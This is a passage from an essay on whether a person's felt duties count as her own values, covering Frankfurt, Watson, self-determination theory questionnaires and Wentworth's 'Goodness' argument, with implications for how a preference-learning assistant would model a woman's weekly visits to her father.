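3. A desire gains no authority merely by being about another desire. She might not care which of her second-order desires wins.
4. Something else must therefore make the volition hers. If it's a third-order desire, the same question arises about that one, and so on without end.
5. If she simply refuses to go any higher, the place where she stops is arbitrary.
6. So the ranking of desires into orders can't be what makes a motive her own.

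The argument depends mostly on the third step. Watson objects that extra desires only "increase the number of contenders." He adds that people deciding what to do don't usually begin by inspecting their desires. Lena asks whether visiting is worth doing. If she decides it is, she will also want her desire to visit to move her, but this second-order volition comes from her judgment and has no special status of its own.

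A second worry is about where higher-order desires come from. Hyun (1999) argues in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity* that moving up a level can never guarantee that a choice expresses someone's autonomy, because indoctrination can produce the higher-order desires too. Perhaps Lena 2's mother used to say that a good daughter doesn't go grudgingly, and Lena 2's wish for the duty to move her is one more internalized norm. Similarly, if Lena 3 spent her twenties among friends who saw family guilt as something to get over, she may have absorbed her rejection of the duty as uncritically as she once absorbed the duty.

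Watson answers the regress for his own theory by arguing that a person can disown one of her values only from the standpoint of others, so if she disowned them all she would have no standpoint left. This is a fairly good reason to stop the regress at her values taken together, but it doesn't show that any single value is her own. "I ought to visit Dad" could still be an old rule that she has since learned to argue for.

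### Frankfurt's replies

In 1971 Frankfurt answered that a person can commit herself decisively to a desire, and that this commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders of desire and leaves no further question to ask. Watson found this lame, and Frankfurt later agreed that it was obscure. *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987) explains it with an example from arithmetic. Someone adds a column of figures and checks the total. She could keep checking forever, but at some point she accepts the answer without reservation, believing that no further accurate check would change her mind. Stopping there isn't arbitrary, because she has no conflict or doubt left to resolve.

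This deals with the fifth step. It helps much less with the origin of higher-order desires, because Lena's confidence that more thought would change nothing could itself come from her upbringing. Bratman pointed to another difficulty, which is that people make decisions they don't identify with. Lena 3 might decide on New Year's Eve that she is done with guilt and find by February that the decision feels like somebody else's. Rostbøll reports that Frankfurt eventually gave up the idea that identification is a kind of decision.

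Frankfurt also came to require wholeheartedness, meaning that a person's higher-order attitudes don't conflict. This improves on the 1971 theory because it recognizes a second way of being divided. Lena 3 may reject her guilt, or she may be conflicted about whether to disown it. In the second case Frankfurt thinks there is no truth about where she stands, so any definite stance a preference learner assigned to her would be fabricated.

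The philosopher David Velleman worries that pursuing wholeheartedness can be unhealthy. *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* (Peeters, 2016) recounts Velleman's example of Freud's patient the Rat Man, who both loved and hated his father. The man acknowledged only the love and repressed the hatred, and Velleman thinks this effort made him ill, rather than the ambivalence itself. Frankfurt replied that repression hides a desire in the unconscious, whereas a person can disown a desire while remaining fully aware of it. The distinction is fair, but from the outside it's hard to tell whether Lena 3 is repressing her guilt or disowning it when she says that it isn't really her.

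*The Faintest Passion* (1992) gives the reply that most clearly stops the regress. The person must be satisfied with the endorsing desire, which means only that she has no tendency to change her condition. Satisfaction requires no belief, decision or approval. Since it isn't a further attitude, the question of what makes that attitude hers doesn't arise.

Rostbøll objects that Frankfurt has described something very like the wanton, who doesn't care about his will either. Frankfurt tries to answer this by requiring that the person's lack of interest in changing be reflective, arising from how she understands and evaluates her own state. But then she seems to be taking a stance, and the regress can start again. Velleman adds that a depressed person may have no interest in changing anything. If Lena 3 became too worn out to mind her Sundays, Frankfurt's test might count her as satisfied with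 being the dutiful daughter. Bratman keeps a version of the idea by treating satisfaction as a structural feature of someone's mind, but he holds that endorsement still requires a policy.

So Frankfurt can stop the regress, but this makes endorsement rather passive, and he hasn't answered the worry about internalized norms. He doesn't think he needs to, because he cares about our present effort to define and manage ourselves, "and not the story of how we came to be" in our situation.

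### Does it matter how she came by the motive?

Many philosophers think it matters how a person came to have a motive. A woman who grew up believing that daughters exist to serve their fathers could be wholehearted and satisfied, and we might still doubt that the belief was her own. Rostbøll has a similar doubt about the willing addict, who may have adapted his approval to a craving he can't resist. Lena 2 may likewise have talked herself into the duty because she knew she would be on the train anyway.

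Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy*, describes an influential early proposal by Gerald Dworkin. To be autonomous, a person must identify with her desires, beliefs and values after critical reflection, and nothing may have influenced that process in a way that makes it alien to her. John Christman turned this into a condition on how a desire developed. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes Christman's view that a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she didn't resist its development when she attended to it, or wouldn't have resisted had she attended. Christman also requires that nothing inhibited her reflection at the time and that she isn't deceiving herself.

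Alfred Mele also argues that whether a value is a person's own depends on its history. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), he imagines Ann, a philosopher who works extremely hard because she cares about philosophy, and Beth, a more relaxed colleague. Their dean has Beth brainwashed overnight so that her values match Ann's. Both may now be wholehearted by Frankfurt's standards, and both act on what they judge worthwhile, as Watson requires. Most people still hesitate to say that the new values are Beth's own, and an account based only on a person's present state can't explain that hesitation.

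Lena picked up the norm on childhood drives to her grandmother's, not through brainwashing. A seven-year-old doesn't attend to how her desires develop, so the hypothetical half of Christman's condition applies, and the test is whether she would have resisted if she had seen what was happening. Lena 2 might accept that this is how families teach things. Or she might be furious to discover that her parents had exaggerated her absent uncle's selfishness to frighten her. On Christman's view, that discovery would cast doubt on whether the duty is her own, even if she had endorsed it for years.

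One objection is that every value has a social origin, so if upbringing disqualifies a motive, people have no motives of their own. Lena 3's belief in her right to a free Sunday would be disqualified along with the duty. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* answers that autonomy requires only the capacity to assess one's values critically, not to have created them from nothing. Only some influences damage that capacity.

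I think—

so Lena 2 might begin, if a friend asked whether the duty was really hers, and then find that she couldn't tell how much of her answer came from her parents. Christman, in *Autonomy, Self Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, takes this difficulty seriously, noting that accounts built on self-reflection appear to assume more self-knowledge than most people can achieve. The encyclopedia's answer does rescue ordinary upbringing, but it also limits what history can contribute. All the Lenas could have sat in the same back seat. Their histories would separate them only if something in one of those histories had damaged her ability to question what she learned.

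### What a learner would have to record

The dispute already bears on recommender systems. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) describes two dimensions of authenticity. Volitional alignment, which Brown takes from Frankfurt, means acting on motives that one reflectively endorses. Self-understanding means knowing what those motives are. Brown's example is a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and wants to be a painter. Her daily attendance at the office would wrongly suggest that she is enthusiastic about the law.

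Social media feeds rank posts largely by how people are likely to react to them. In a simplified formula that Brown takes from Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, a predicted like has a weight of 1, a comment 3 and a share 10. The formula also includes viewing time and penalties for things like clickbait. Brown imagines someone who stops at a video for twelve seconds. The viewer may enjoy such videos, think them a waste of time, hate them but watch anyway, or have looked up because his spouse was talking. The twelve seconds count the same in every case. Brown concludes that recommenders relying on these signals foster misalignment by design.

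Some choices, such as setting a limit on one's own behavior, are more informative because they are good evidence of a person's desires about their own desires. Brown cites an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song in which 78 percent of participants set binding limits on their own screen time and kept using them through the final weeks.

A designer who wanted to record endorsement would still have to decide what to record. Suppose a man who reads celebrity gossip on his phone judges it worthless, has no wish to stop wanting it, and has a policy of ignoring it on weekdays. Watson's account counts against showing him gossip, Frankfurt's allows it, and Bratman's allows it only on weekends. He would answer no to both "Is this worth your time?" and "Do you wish you wanted this less?", but only the first answer is a reason not to show him gossip.

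The designer must also choose between recording what people have endorsed and what they would endorse. Recording only actual endorsement accurately leaves Lena 4's entry blank. Filling it in requires predicting what she would endorse if she reflected, and that depends on the conditions under which she reflects. A system can also change what people endorse by asking them about it. Brown suggests that the lawyer might have formed her desire to paint only after a colleague asked whether she had always seen herself as a lawyer.

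Such prompts can mislead. In another of Brown's cases, Farah, a progressive Muslim woman from a conservative family, keeps seeing posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. She infers that she behaves like one and limits contact with her relatives to compensate. But the system may have chosen the posts because of her London neighborhood. Brown therefore wants recommenders to show users which similarities they rely on. If an assistant told Lena 4 that she plans her weeks like people who resent their parents, she might reconsider her Sundays because of a pattern that had nothing to do with her.

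Endorsement may also come in degrees. For Frankfurt, a disowned desire has no place among a person's priorities, while an accepted desire has some place, however low. Watson draws a similar line between a celibate who thinks he is giving up something good and a man who thinks his sexual desires are the devil's work and sees no loss in abstaining. But a person can accept some desires more fully than others. Lena 2 might endorse seeing her father, be less sure about doing it weekly, and reject the part of the duty that forbids her to leave before four. If her assistant stored a single yes for the whole arrangement, it would keep booking the late train to comply with a rule she rejects.

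## Introjected and identified motives: how psychologists measure the difference

If Lena 2 is sure about seeing her father but less sure about doing it every week, a questionnaire can record that difference by degree. Psychologists have scored motives by degree since the 1980s, mostly within self-determination theory, which Edward Deci and Richard Ryan built around how far people experience their actions as their own. They order motives from the most controlled to the most autonomous. The last column of the table below gives a reason Lena might offer for each.

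| Motive | The person acts because of | Lena's reason for visiting |
|---|---|---|
| External | rewards or punishments from others | "Dad sulks all week if I don't." |
| Introjected | guilt, shame or self-esteem | "I'd feel like a terrible daughter." |
| Identified | the importance she sees in the action | "It matters to me that he has company." |
| Integrated | its fit with her other values and her identity | "Looking after family is a big part of my life." |
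| Intrinsic | enjoyment | "He's funny, and he makes good soup." |

Flunger, Lilleholt and colleagues (2024), in *Testing self-supportive strategies to regulate autonomy and motivation*, group the first two motives as controlled and the other three as autonomous. This puts the main division between introjected and identified motives, although both come from inside the person. Ryan and Connell (1989), in *Perceived Locus of Causality and Internalization*, explain why. An observer would count anything that starts inside Lena as internal, but she can experience guilt as a force acting on her even when nobody else is pressuring her. Watson said much the same about the super-ego.

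Müller, Thomas and colleagues (2021) note in *University Students' Basic Psychological Needs, Motivation, and Vitality Before and During COVID-19* that people with identified motives may still feel conflict when something more attractive comes up, as Lena 2 might when her friend proposes the Sunday hike. In theory, integrated motives don't create this conflict, because they already fit with everything else the person values. They are also the closest match to what philosophers mean by endorsement. But standard questionnaires measure integration poorly, so Müller and colleagues left it out of their study.

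### From reasons to scores

Ryan and Connell began by asking schoolchildren why they did their homework and classwork, tried to answer questions in class, and tried to do well at school. They drew up a list of 34 reasons, and 355 children in grades three to six rated how true each one was for them on a four-point scale.

Four of the reasons for doing homework illustrate the sequence Ryan and Connell were looking for: because the teacher will yell, because I'd be ashamed, because I want to learn, and because it's fun. If motives form a sequence, ratings of neighboring reasons should correlate more strongly than ratings of distant ones. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation.) Neighboring reasons correlated at .30, .34 and .41, reasons two steps apart at only .12 and .09, and the two ends at −.16. The researchers dropped eight reasons whose ratings fit badly or varied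 too little, gave the remaining 26 to children in three more school districts, and found the same pattern in each.

They then turned to behavior closer to Lena's, asking students, for example, why they would keep a promise to a friend or why they wouldn't hit someone when angry. The researchers offered no intrinsic reasons for these behaviors because they thought it made no sense to say that someone keeps a promise "because it's fun."

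The introjected reasons on their lists include "Because I'll feel ashamed of myself if I don't," "Because it bothers me when I don't" and "Because I want people to like me." The identified reasons include "Because I want to understand the subject" and a sentence that begins "Because I think it's important to." Each item records why someone does something, but not whether she has thought about that reason and endorses it.

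Lena 2 and Lena 3 could both rate the item about shame as very true. The item about importance is more useful, because anyone who agrees with it is reporting a judgment. It should separate Lena 2, who thinks the visits are important, from Lena 3, who doesn't think she has to make them. But Lena 4 would probably agree with it too, without ever having considered whether the visits are important.

Psychologists also disagree about whether "I'm supposed to," a natural way to express felt obligation, is an external or an introjected reason. Ryan and Connell count "Because that's what I'm supposed to do" as external, alongside getting into trouble. Brambilla and Assor (2020), in *Understanding the psychology of religion*, quote a scale for Christians that counts attending church because "one is supposed to go" as introjected. Lena 3 would very likely say that she is supposed to visit her father,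 which would raise her external score on the first questionnaire and her introjected score on the second.

### Do the two motives have different effects?

The scale for Christians comes from *Two Types of Religious Internalization and Their Relations to Religious Orientations* (1993), by Ryan, Scott Rigby and Kristi King. According to the summary of its results in *Adolescent Religious Motivation* (2022), by Hardy, Nelson and colleagues, Christian college students with higher introjection scores tended to be more depressed and have lower self-esteem. Those with higher identification scores tended to be less depressed, have higher self-esteem and attend church more often.

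The scale makes the contrast sharper than it should be, so the result supports the theory less strongly than it seems to. One of the identified items that Brambilla and Assor quote is about turning to God "because I enjoy spending time with Him," but enjoyment is an intrinsic motive. Lena 2 rarely enjoys her Sundays, so she would score low on a similar item about her father, however important she thinks the visits are. One introjected item gives God's disapproval as the reason for praying, and for a believer that disapproval is close to an ordinary threat of punishment.

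Hardy and colleagues used a newer scale that scores external motives separately, and combined five samples totaling 2,982 American adolescents. Identified religious motivation was again associated with better outcomes, such as more prosocial behavior and less mental illness, while external motivation was mostly associated with worse ones. Introjected motivation had little association with either. Some of the harm that the 1993 study attributed to introjection may therefore have come from external pressure, though the two studies also differ in age group and in the outcomes they measured.

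A smaller study, *Effects of religion and type of religious internalization on the mental health* (2006), covered 82 Muslim and 37 Christian high school students in Shiraz, Iran. The students' type of internalization was related to all four parts of a general health questionnaire, but their religion was related only to physical symptoms.

Richard Koestner and colleagues applied the distinction to politics in *Identified and Introjected Forms of Political Internalization* (1996). People who followed politics for identified reasons tended to look for information before making up their minds. Those with introjected reasons relied more on the opinions of people who mattered to them, were easier to persuade, and had more mixed feelings about the results. If the same holds for family duties, an assistant should be careful about making suggestions to someone like Lena 3, because she might accept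 a plan mostly because the assistant had proposed it.

Far more data come from schools. *Student Motivation and Associated Outcomes*, a 2021 meta-analysis by Joshua Howard and colleagues, combined 344 samples with 223,209 participants. Identified motivation was especially closely related to persistence. Introjected motivation was also related to persistence, but also to signs of ill-being. In a 2021 meta-analysis of 124 workplace samples, Anja Van den Broeck and colleagues found that identified motivation predicted performance better than introjected motivation, which again had both positive and negative correlates.

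Someone who acts out of guilt may keep going for a long time, so Lena's 48 visits in a year give a preference learner poor evidence that guilt isn't her motive. Her well-being might be more informative, but identified and introjected motives often differ only modestly in how they relate to well-being. In two of Ryan and Connell's samples, with 186 and 304 students, identified reasons for treating others well correlated with feeling close to one's mother at .27 and .21, and introjected reasons at .12 and .11. Even the largest correlation accounts for only about 7 percent of the variation in closeness.

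Someone who acts from guilt may still care about the other person. Among 268 elementary school children, empathy correlated with introjected reasons (.31) almost as strongly as with identified ones (.34). Lena 3 may care about her father as much as Lena 2 does.

Some evidence suggests that the two motives respond differently to worry. Kramer, van de Wetering and colleagues (2026), in *Youth Perspectives on the Climate Crisis*, surveyed 327 young people in and around Rotterdam. Those who saw climate-friendly behavior as personally important reported more of it regardless of how worried they were. Behavior depended more on worry when introjected motivation was high, and also when intrinsic motivation was high. The researchers measured behavior with a single question, so this evidence is only suggestive. If family visits work the same way, Lena 3 would visit most reliably in weeks when she was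 anxious about her father, while Lena 2 would also visit in weeks when she wasn't.

### What the correlations leave open

Nearly all of this evidence comes from questionnaires that people filled in about themselves, often in one sitting, so it doesn't show that acting from guilt makes anyone unhappy. Depression may make a student more likely to choose "I'd feel bad about myself" as a reason for everything she does. Or her upbringing may have caused both the guilt and the depression. In studies that Brambilla and Assor review, young people had more introjected motives if their parents showed more warmth when their children took religious duties seriously, and disappointment when they didn't. Such parents may well have made their children less happy in other ways too.

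Comparisons between people are also weak evidence of what would happen to any one of them. Even if people who visit out of guilt are less happy on average, Lena 3 might be no happier if her guilt disappeared, and she might miss her father.

A more basic limit is that people don't always know why they act. Ryan and Connell studied the reasons people give for their actions and treated the real causes as a separate matter. They added that reports of introjection are particularly prone to bias, because it involves guilt and rigid standards, and that clinical methods often reveal it better than questionnaires do. Someone who needs to think of herself as a loving daughter has a motive for choosing "it's important to me" over "I'd be ashamed." If she does, an assistant that relied on her ratings would record an identified motive, even though an introjected one led her to choose that answer.

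Suppose none of this were a problem and the guilt did make Lena unhappy. That would be a good reason to help her with it, but it wouldn't show whether she endorses the duty. People endorse many duties that make them miserable, such as nursing a dying parent.

### Avoiding guilt and seeking pride

Introjected motives come in two forms, which Flunger and colleagues call avoidance and approach. Someone with an avoidance motive acts to avoid losing self-esteem, while someone with an approach motive acts to gain it. Lena might take the train because she dreads feeling like a bad daughter all evening, or because she likes feeling like a good one on the way home.

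Ryan and Connell put approach reasons, such as wanting the teacher to think well of you, in the same category as avoidance reasons, such as not wanting to feel ashamed. According to Müller and colleagues, later studies linked approach reasons to greater well-being and life satisfaction but found no significant relation between avoidance reasons and either. Müller and colleagues' own surveys of students in Austria and Germany, 1,139 before the pandemic and 1,835 during the switch to distance learning, also supported scoring the two separately, because they related differently to vitality, the feeling of being alive and full of energy.

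This may partly explain why introjection has such mixed correlates elsewhere. A scale that combines the two forms would give different results depending on how many of its items were about pride.

An assistant can miss pride more easily than dread. Suppose it congratulates Lena on visiting her father for the tenth Sunday in a row. She enjoys the message and starts to care about the streak, and in the eleventh week she visits with a bad cold to keep it going. Her messages sound cheerful, but she is going to protect her opinion of herself, which is no more evidence that she endorses a weekly duty than dread would be. Visiting for this reason may also be worse for her father, who catches her cold.

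### Adding the scores up

Researchers often want one number for how autonomous someone's motivation is. The usual choice is the Relative Autonomy Index, which Wendy Grolnick and Ryan used with schoolchildren in 1987. In its common form it is

$$\text{RAI} = 2 \times \text{intrinsic} + \text{identified} - \text{introjected} - 2 \times \text{external}$$

The weights follow the order of the sequence, with the two ends counting double. The index can help predict outcomes. Ryan and Connell report that it was closely related to how well elementary school children remembered what they had read. But it has a serious flaw for identifying duties.

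For example, two people might rate their reasons for visiting on a scale from 1 to 7. Lena gives 2 for intrinsic reasons, 6 for identified, 6 for introjected and 1 for external. Her cousin, who visits mostly out of habit, gives 2 for each of the first three and 1 for external.

$$\text{Lena 2: } 2(2) + 6 - 6 - 2(1) = 2$$

$$\text{Cousin: } 2(2) + 2 - 2 - 2(1) = 2$$

They get the same score, although Lena 2 strongly feels the duty and believes in it, and her cousin does neither. If her father moved two hours away, Lena 2 would want help with train travel and would be upset if the visits lapsed. In the same situation, her cousin might not think about visiting again. An assistant that stored only the score would have no reason to treat them differently.

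The example isn't unusual, because adding the same number of points to the identified and introjected scores never changes the index, and in real data the two scores tend to rise together. Across Ryan and Connell's samples, their correlations ranged from .46 to .69. If the two scores vary about equally, their difference, which is all the index uses from this pair, accounts for only 16 to 27 percent of their combined variation. Some of what the index leaves out is noise, because some people rate everything highly. But the 1993 study of religion found that evangelical teenagers scored higher than a comparison group on both introjection and identification, and subtracting one score from the other would hide at least part of that difference.

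Subtraction also relies on the assumption that feeling bound by a duty counts against valuing it. Lena 2 is a counterexample, and cross-cultural researchers have other objections.

So a preference learner should keep the introjected and identified scores separate. This takes no extra measurement, since the questionnaires already produce both. High scores on both suggest a duty the person both feels and believes in. A high introjected score with a low identified one suggests a duty like Lena 3's. Neither pattern is proof, and even with separate scores the learner can't tell Lena 2 from Lena 4, because they would fill in the form the same way.

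### The ought self and the ideal self

The psychologist Tory Higgins made a different distinction in *Self-Discrepancy* (1987), between the actual self, meaning the attributes someone thinks she has, and two standards she may compare it with. Her ideal self has the attributes she hopes or wishes to have, and her ought self has those she believes it is her duty to have. Each standard can be her own or one she attributes to somebody else, such as a parent.

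To measure the gaps, researchers ask people to list attributes for each self. They count the words on the actual-self list that contradict words on the ideal or ought list, and subtract the number that match. Higgins predicted that people who fall short of their ideals would feel dejected, with sadness and disappointment, while people who fall short of their oughts would feel agitated, with anxiety and guilt.

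Early experiments supported this. Timothy Strauman and Higgins (1987) had people complete sentences that were supposedly about others but contained attributes from their own lists. Reminders of unmet ideals made people more dejected, and reminders of unmet oughts made them more agitated. Later researchers had more trouble reproducing these specific links. June Tangney and colleagues (1998) found that people prone to shame had larger gaps of every kind, and that proneness to guilt, once separated from shame, was largely unrelated to any of them. Higgins replied in 1999 that the specific links appear only under certain conditions, for instance when a gap is large and currently on the person's mind. He may well be right, but these conditions make the theory harder to refute. In a 2019 meta-analysis, Tyler Mason and colleagues found that people with larger gaps tend to have more psychological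 problems. The evidence is therefore stronger for the general claim that falling short of one's standards goes with distress than for the claim that each kind of shortfall is linked to its own emotion. So an assistant shouldn't infer from Lena's anxiety that an "ought" is behind it.

Lena 2 stands behind being dutiful, but she may not dream of spending her Sundays in her father's kitchen, so "dutiful" would appear on her ought list and perhaps not on her ideal list. A designer who treated the ideal self as what she endorses and the ought self as mere pressure would therefore get her wrong. That mistake is more tempting now that researchers have begun testing recommendations based on people's ideal preferences. Higgins's distinction between standpoints is more helpful. Lena 3 could put "visits every week" on the list of what her father thinks she ought to be and leave it off her own ought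 list, while Lena 2 would put it on both.

The gaps would show very little about either of them, because both visit nearly every week. Lena 3 has almost no discrepancy when measured against her father's standard.

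## Whether a duty can also be something a person wants

Lena 2 would put "visits every week" on her own ought list, and she might add that she wants to be a daughter who visits. Some writers would tell her she is confused, because they think a "should" comes from other people and her values are what she would still care about if she ignored it. If they are right, a preference learner can leave duties out.

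### Never acting because one "should"

In a 2015 series of essays on guilt, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares advises people never to do anything because they "should." He describes a friend who couldn't make herself clean her room. He suggested that she stop forcing herself, which he thinks would help her whichever way it turned out. She might discover that she doesn't care about a clean room, in which case the mess is no problem. Or she might start to worry about the mess because part of her wants it gone, and then she could find a time to clean because she wanted to.

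Soares proposes a thought experiment in which you promise yourself that you will never again do something just because you should, then notice how you feel. If you feel relieved, you were probably forcing yourself to do things that weren't best. If you feel anxious ("but then when will I help anyone?"), the anxiety points to something you care about. In one of his examples, a person wants an ice cream but thinks she should give the money to the Against Malaria Foundation. After making the promise, she may find that she has no interest in helping strangers. Soares thinks she will more likely find that she wants both to have the ice cream and to help strangers, and that she can weigh these wants against each other.

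Soares's advice leaves room for duty. He lets people say they "should" do something once they have concluded that it is the best option, and he expects most altruists to remain altruists. But he thinks real moral commitments feel like a privilege. His model is Irena Sendler, who smuggled Jewish children to safety during the Holocaust and resumed the work after surviving torture and a death sentence. He advises people to drop the parts of their morality that feel like a burden.

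Suppose the Lenas try the promise on a Saturday evening. The promise could be useful to Lena 4, who would finally have to ask herself whether she wants to go. Lena 2 pictures her father setting the table for one and realizes that she would hate that. Soares would count this as wanting to visit, and Lena 2 could keep visiting with a better idea of why she does it.

Lena 3 is a harder case because she has already made something like this promise and still feels terrible on Sunday morning. Soares would take her anxiety as a sign that part of her wants to go, but an internalized norm also produces anxiety, whether or not she values what the norm protects. She would have to work out whether she is anxious about what her father will eat or about being a bad daughter, and she may well be anxious about both.

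Relief at the thought of dropping a duty can also be a misleading sign of what a person wants. A man who has spent a year nursing his dying mother might feel enormous relief at the thought of stopping and still be sure that he wants to continue. Soares admits that people who drop their "shoulds" may go through a selfish phase. He expects most of them to come back with more energy than before, but he gives no data for this.

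The messy room is also a convenient example, because the mess bothers only the friend. If Lena finds that she doesn't care about the lunches and stops going, her father loses her company, and her not caring doesn't settle whether she owed him the lunches. The thought experiment may help many people who feel guilty, as advice about motivation, but it doesn't show that a "should" is never one of a person's values. It even assumes that some are, since Lena 2's worry shows that she cared all along about something she had been calling a duty.

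### Wentworth's argument

John Wentworth, who also works on AI alignment, makes a more theoretical case in *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (2025). He looks for his own values by imagining things and noticing which ones feel "yummy," meaning that they arouse longing and a sense that he would be more complete with them. His examples include a great night of dancing, physical fights with friends, and a mathematical framework for the internal structure of minds. By contrast, he learned about goodness from adults, who told him not to steal, to share with other kids, to follow rules, and not to pick his nose.

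1. A person's values are the things that her mind treats as worth pursuing.
2. She can't simply look them up, but the yearning she feels when she imagines something is evidence of how much she values it.
3. "Goodness," as people actually use the word, is whatever messages they spread about what other people should value.
4. Those messages spread for many reasons. Some help people trust one another, some express disgust, some make children easier to manage, and some serve political ends.
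5. People mostly can't choose what they yearn for, so a message that they should value something often fails to make them value it.
6. Therefore something can belong to Goodness without being one of her values.

Wentworth concludes that people should keep the parts of Goodness that serve their values in the long run and drop the rest. He warns against imitating "Albert," an imaginary man who drops all of it at once and ends up broke, in prison, or shut out of communities that depend on trust.

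The second premise needs careful wording. The post says that values are "roughly" the yearning itself, but in the discussion that followed, Wentworth said they are the things in the world that trigger that feeling. He also rejected a critic's suggestion that by values he meant whatever feels good right now.

The argument is valid, and Lena 3 seems to be an example of its conclusion. But the conclusion is only that duties and values *can* differ. Wentworth says that they overlap in loving connection, such as the bond between parent and child, which is a very large part of both. To show that what feels like a "should" is never one of Lena's values, he would also need the premise that nobody values anything without yearning for it, which several of his critics attacked.

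### Norms that people make their own

Steven Byrnes, who proposed the approval reward, commented on Wentworth's post that it leaves out norms a person has internalized. He distinguishes these from norms she hasn't internalized and from desires she has independently of any norm. He imagines a twelve-year-old girl who loves the look of a crop top with giant sweatpants, a style she picked up from older teenagers and celebrities. She rolls her eyes when her parents tell her that kindness is a virtue. At night she arranges her pillows in a way she has never mentioned to anyone. Wentworth's contrast between Goodness and values fits the lecture on kindness and the pillows, but not the outfit, because she got the idea from other people and is sincerely enthusiastic about it.

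Wentworth accepted this and answered that the style is one of the girl's values if the style itself arouses yearning in her. If she mostly feels social anxiety or a yearning to be liked, the style isn't one of her values, though being liked may be. He said it makes no difference whether other people gave her the idea.

If the origin of a value doesn't matter, the story about parents and nose-picking can't show that any particular duty isn't Lena's own; only her feelings about that duty can. And if Byrnes is right about approval reward, even her feelings may be hard to sort, because the girl's love of the outfit and her wish to be liked could have the same source.

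Internalized norms motivate both Lena 2 and Lena 3. Wentworth's answer would separate them by whether they feel yearning or anxiety, which is close to how psychologists separate identified from introjected motives. But Lena 2 may not feel much yearning on a wet Sunday in November. Another commenter described a similar case, in which a person holds "help sick friends" as a considered and endorsed value but feels no yearning at the thought of buying a friend's groceries and driving over to leave them on the doorstep, and mostly finds it annoying.

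Wentworth could reply that the yearning is for the result. The commenter may long for the friend to get better, and the shopping is a means to that. This may explain Lena 2, who feels nothing about the train but minds the thought of her father eating alone. It works less well for duties without an attractive result, such as keeping a promise to someone who has died, or visiting a father who was never kind. People endorse such duties, sometimes very firmly. If Wentworth insists that they must be yearning for something, it is hard to see what would count as evidence against his view.

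Yearning also fades with familiarity. One reader observed that a relationship feels much more exciting when it is new than ten years later, even though it is far more valuable by then. Lena 1 may have stopped longing for Sunday lunch because she knows she will get it.

Part of this disagreement is about the word "values". Byrnes thought "desires" would be a better name for what Wentworth was describing, and the commenter with the sick friends agreed. Wentworth explains in *The ambiguity of human values is a feature not a bug* that when he talks about what AI should be aligned with, he often says "values" because the word doesn't commit him to any particular kind of thing. That is sensible while nobody knows what the target is. But if the word is that open, he can't use it to rule out the commenter's endorsed value just because no yearning comes with it.

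People can also yearn for things they don't endorse. A third commenter compared a heroin addict with a gay man, each living in a society that condemns what he longs for. On Wentworth's account, both men have a conflict between their values and Goodness, but the commenter thought any good account should tell them apart. The commenter suggested that they differ in what they want to want, since the addict is right that he doesn't want to want heroin, while the gay man who hates his own attraction is wrong about himself. Wentworth treats heroin as overwriting a person's values. He says people have good reason to avoid this beforehand but, once it has happened, no particular reason of their own to undo it. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that many addicts badly want to quit.

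### The sadist, and learning what one values

The computer engineer Wei Dai asked Wentworth about a sadist who takes great pleasure in torturing animals but whose parents and neighbors all taught him that it is wrong. On Wentworth's account, torture seems to be among this man's values, while the prohibition is merely Goodness, so he should respect the prohibition only as far as doing so lets him torture more animals in the long run.

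Wentworth pointed out that the sadist has practical reasons for restraint, since he probably wants to stay friends with people who care about animals. Otherwise, Wentworth accepted the implication. If nearly all humans enjoyed torturing animals, he said, then they should, *according to their own values*, torture lots of them. He thinks people resist this mostly because they want their own values to be universally right.

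Someone could agree with Wentworth about what the sadist values and still think the sadist ought to leave the animals alone. Wei Dai goes further and doubts that yearnings alone determine what a person values. Wei Dai thinks both yearnings and absorbed norms could be sources of a person's real values, and that working out which to keep may take much more philosophy. Until then, on this view, people should avoid anything that might turn out to be terrible by their real values. A preference learner that ignored every "should" would therefore discard evidence about what a person values.

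An earlier essay by Wentworth and David Lorell contains a gentler answer to the sadist. They argue that people learn about their own values from feelings of reward, much as they learn about the world from what they see. These feelings can mislead. Someone disgusted by a dish of ant larvae may know that she has a built-in aversion to putting insects in her mouth. The aversion explains her disgust, so the disgust is poor evidence that she disvalues the dish. Similarly, if a sadist is sure that his brain automatically rewards him when he hurts someone, his pleasure is weaker evidence that he values hurting people.

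Lena 3 could apply this to her guilt, and a small calculation shows how far it would get her. Suppose she starts with a probability of one half that she values the visits ($V$). Independently, there is a probability of one half that her upbringing would make her feel guilty about missing them in any case ($T$). Either one is enough to cause guilt ($G$), and nothing else causes it. Then

$$P(V \mid G) = \frac{0.5}{0.75} \approx 0.67, \qquad P(V \mid G, T) = 0.5$$

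Her guilt raises the probability that she values the visits from one half to two thirds. Then she remembers the conversations in the car about her uncle and becomes certain of $T$, and the probability drops back to one half. Explaining her guilt by her upbringing therefore removes her evidence that she values the visits, but it gives her no evidence that she *doesn't*. People who say "that's just how my parents raised me" often assume they have such evidence.

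Some readers doubted that there are values to learn about. One argued that a person who tries a new food and dislikes it has learned about the food, and that if she turns away from something she used to value, her values have changed. Another asked how any feeling could be an error if values don't exist apart from feelings. The reply compared this to someone watching a computer-generated apple on television when half the screen turns blue. Although no real apple exists, she concludes that the television is broken, not that half the apple has become a blue square. The analogy works for a blue square because it looks nothing like an apple. Lena 3's guilt is more like a brown patch on the apple, which could be a bruise or a fault in the screen.

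### What a norm does for other people

One of Wentworth's commenters defended Goodness as part of how societies get people to cooperate, and said that someone who stops following it while everyone else still complies may do very well at their expense. Wentworth replied that most people don't like harming others, and that he would try to stop the ones who do. The commenter was less optimistic, pointing out that people in most places and times considered wars of conquest glorious. The commenter thinks humans have as much empathy as they do mainly because of generations of moral teaching.

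Wentworth answered this kind of worry in *Rejecting "Goodness" Does Not Mean Hammering The Defect Button* (2025), where the "defect button" stands for exploiting others whenever convenient. He compares the dispute to old arguments about religion, in which an atheist can admit that a society works better when most people follow Christian rules about honesty, yet refuse to accept the whole Bible, including its approval of killing everyone in Jericho. Likewise, people can keep the norms that build trust without accepting everything else called Goodness. A reader asked how anyone is supposed to pick out the good parts, since the bundles of norms that exist today beat their competitors and a bundle containing only the nice parts might not.

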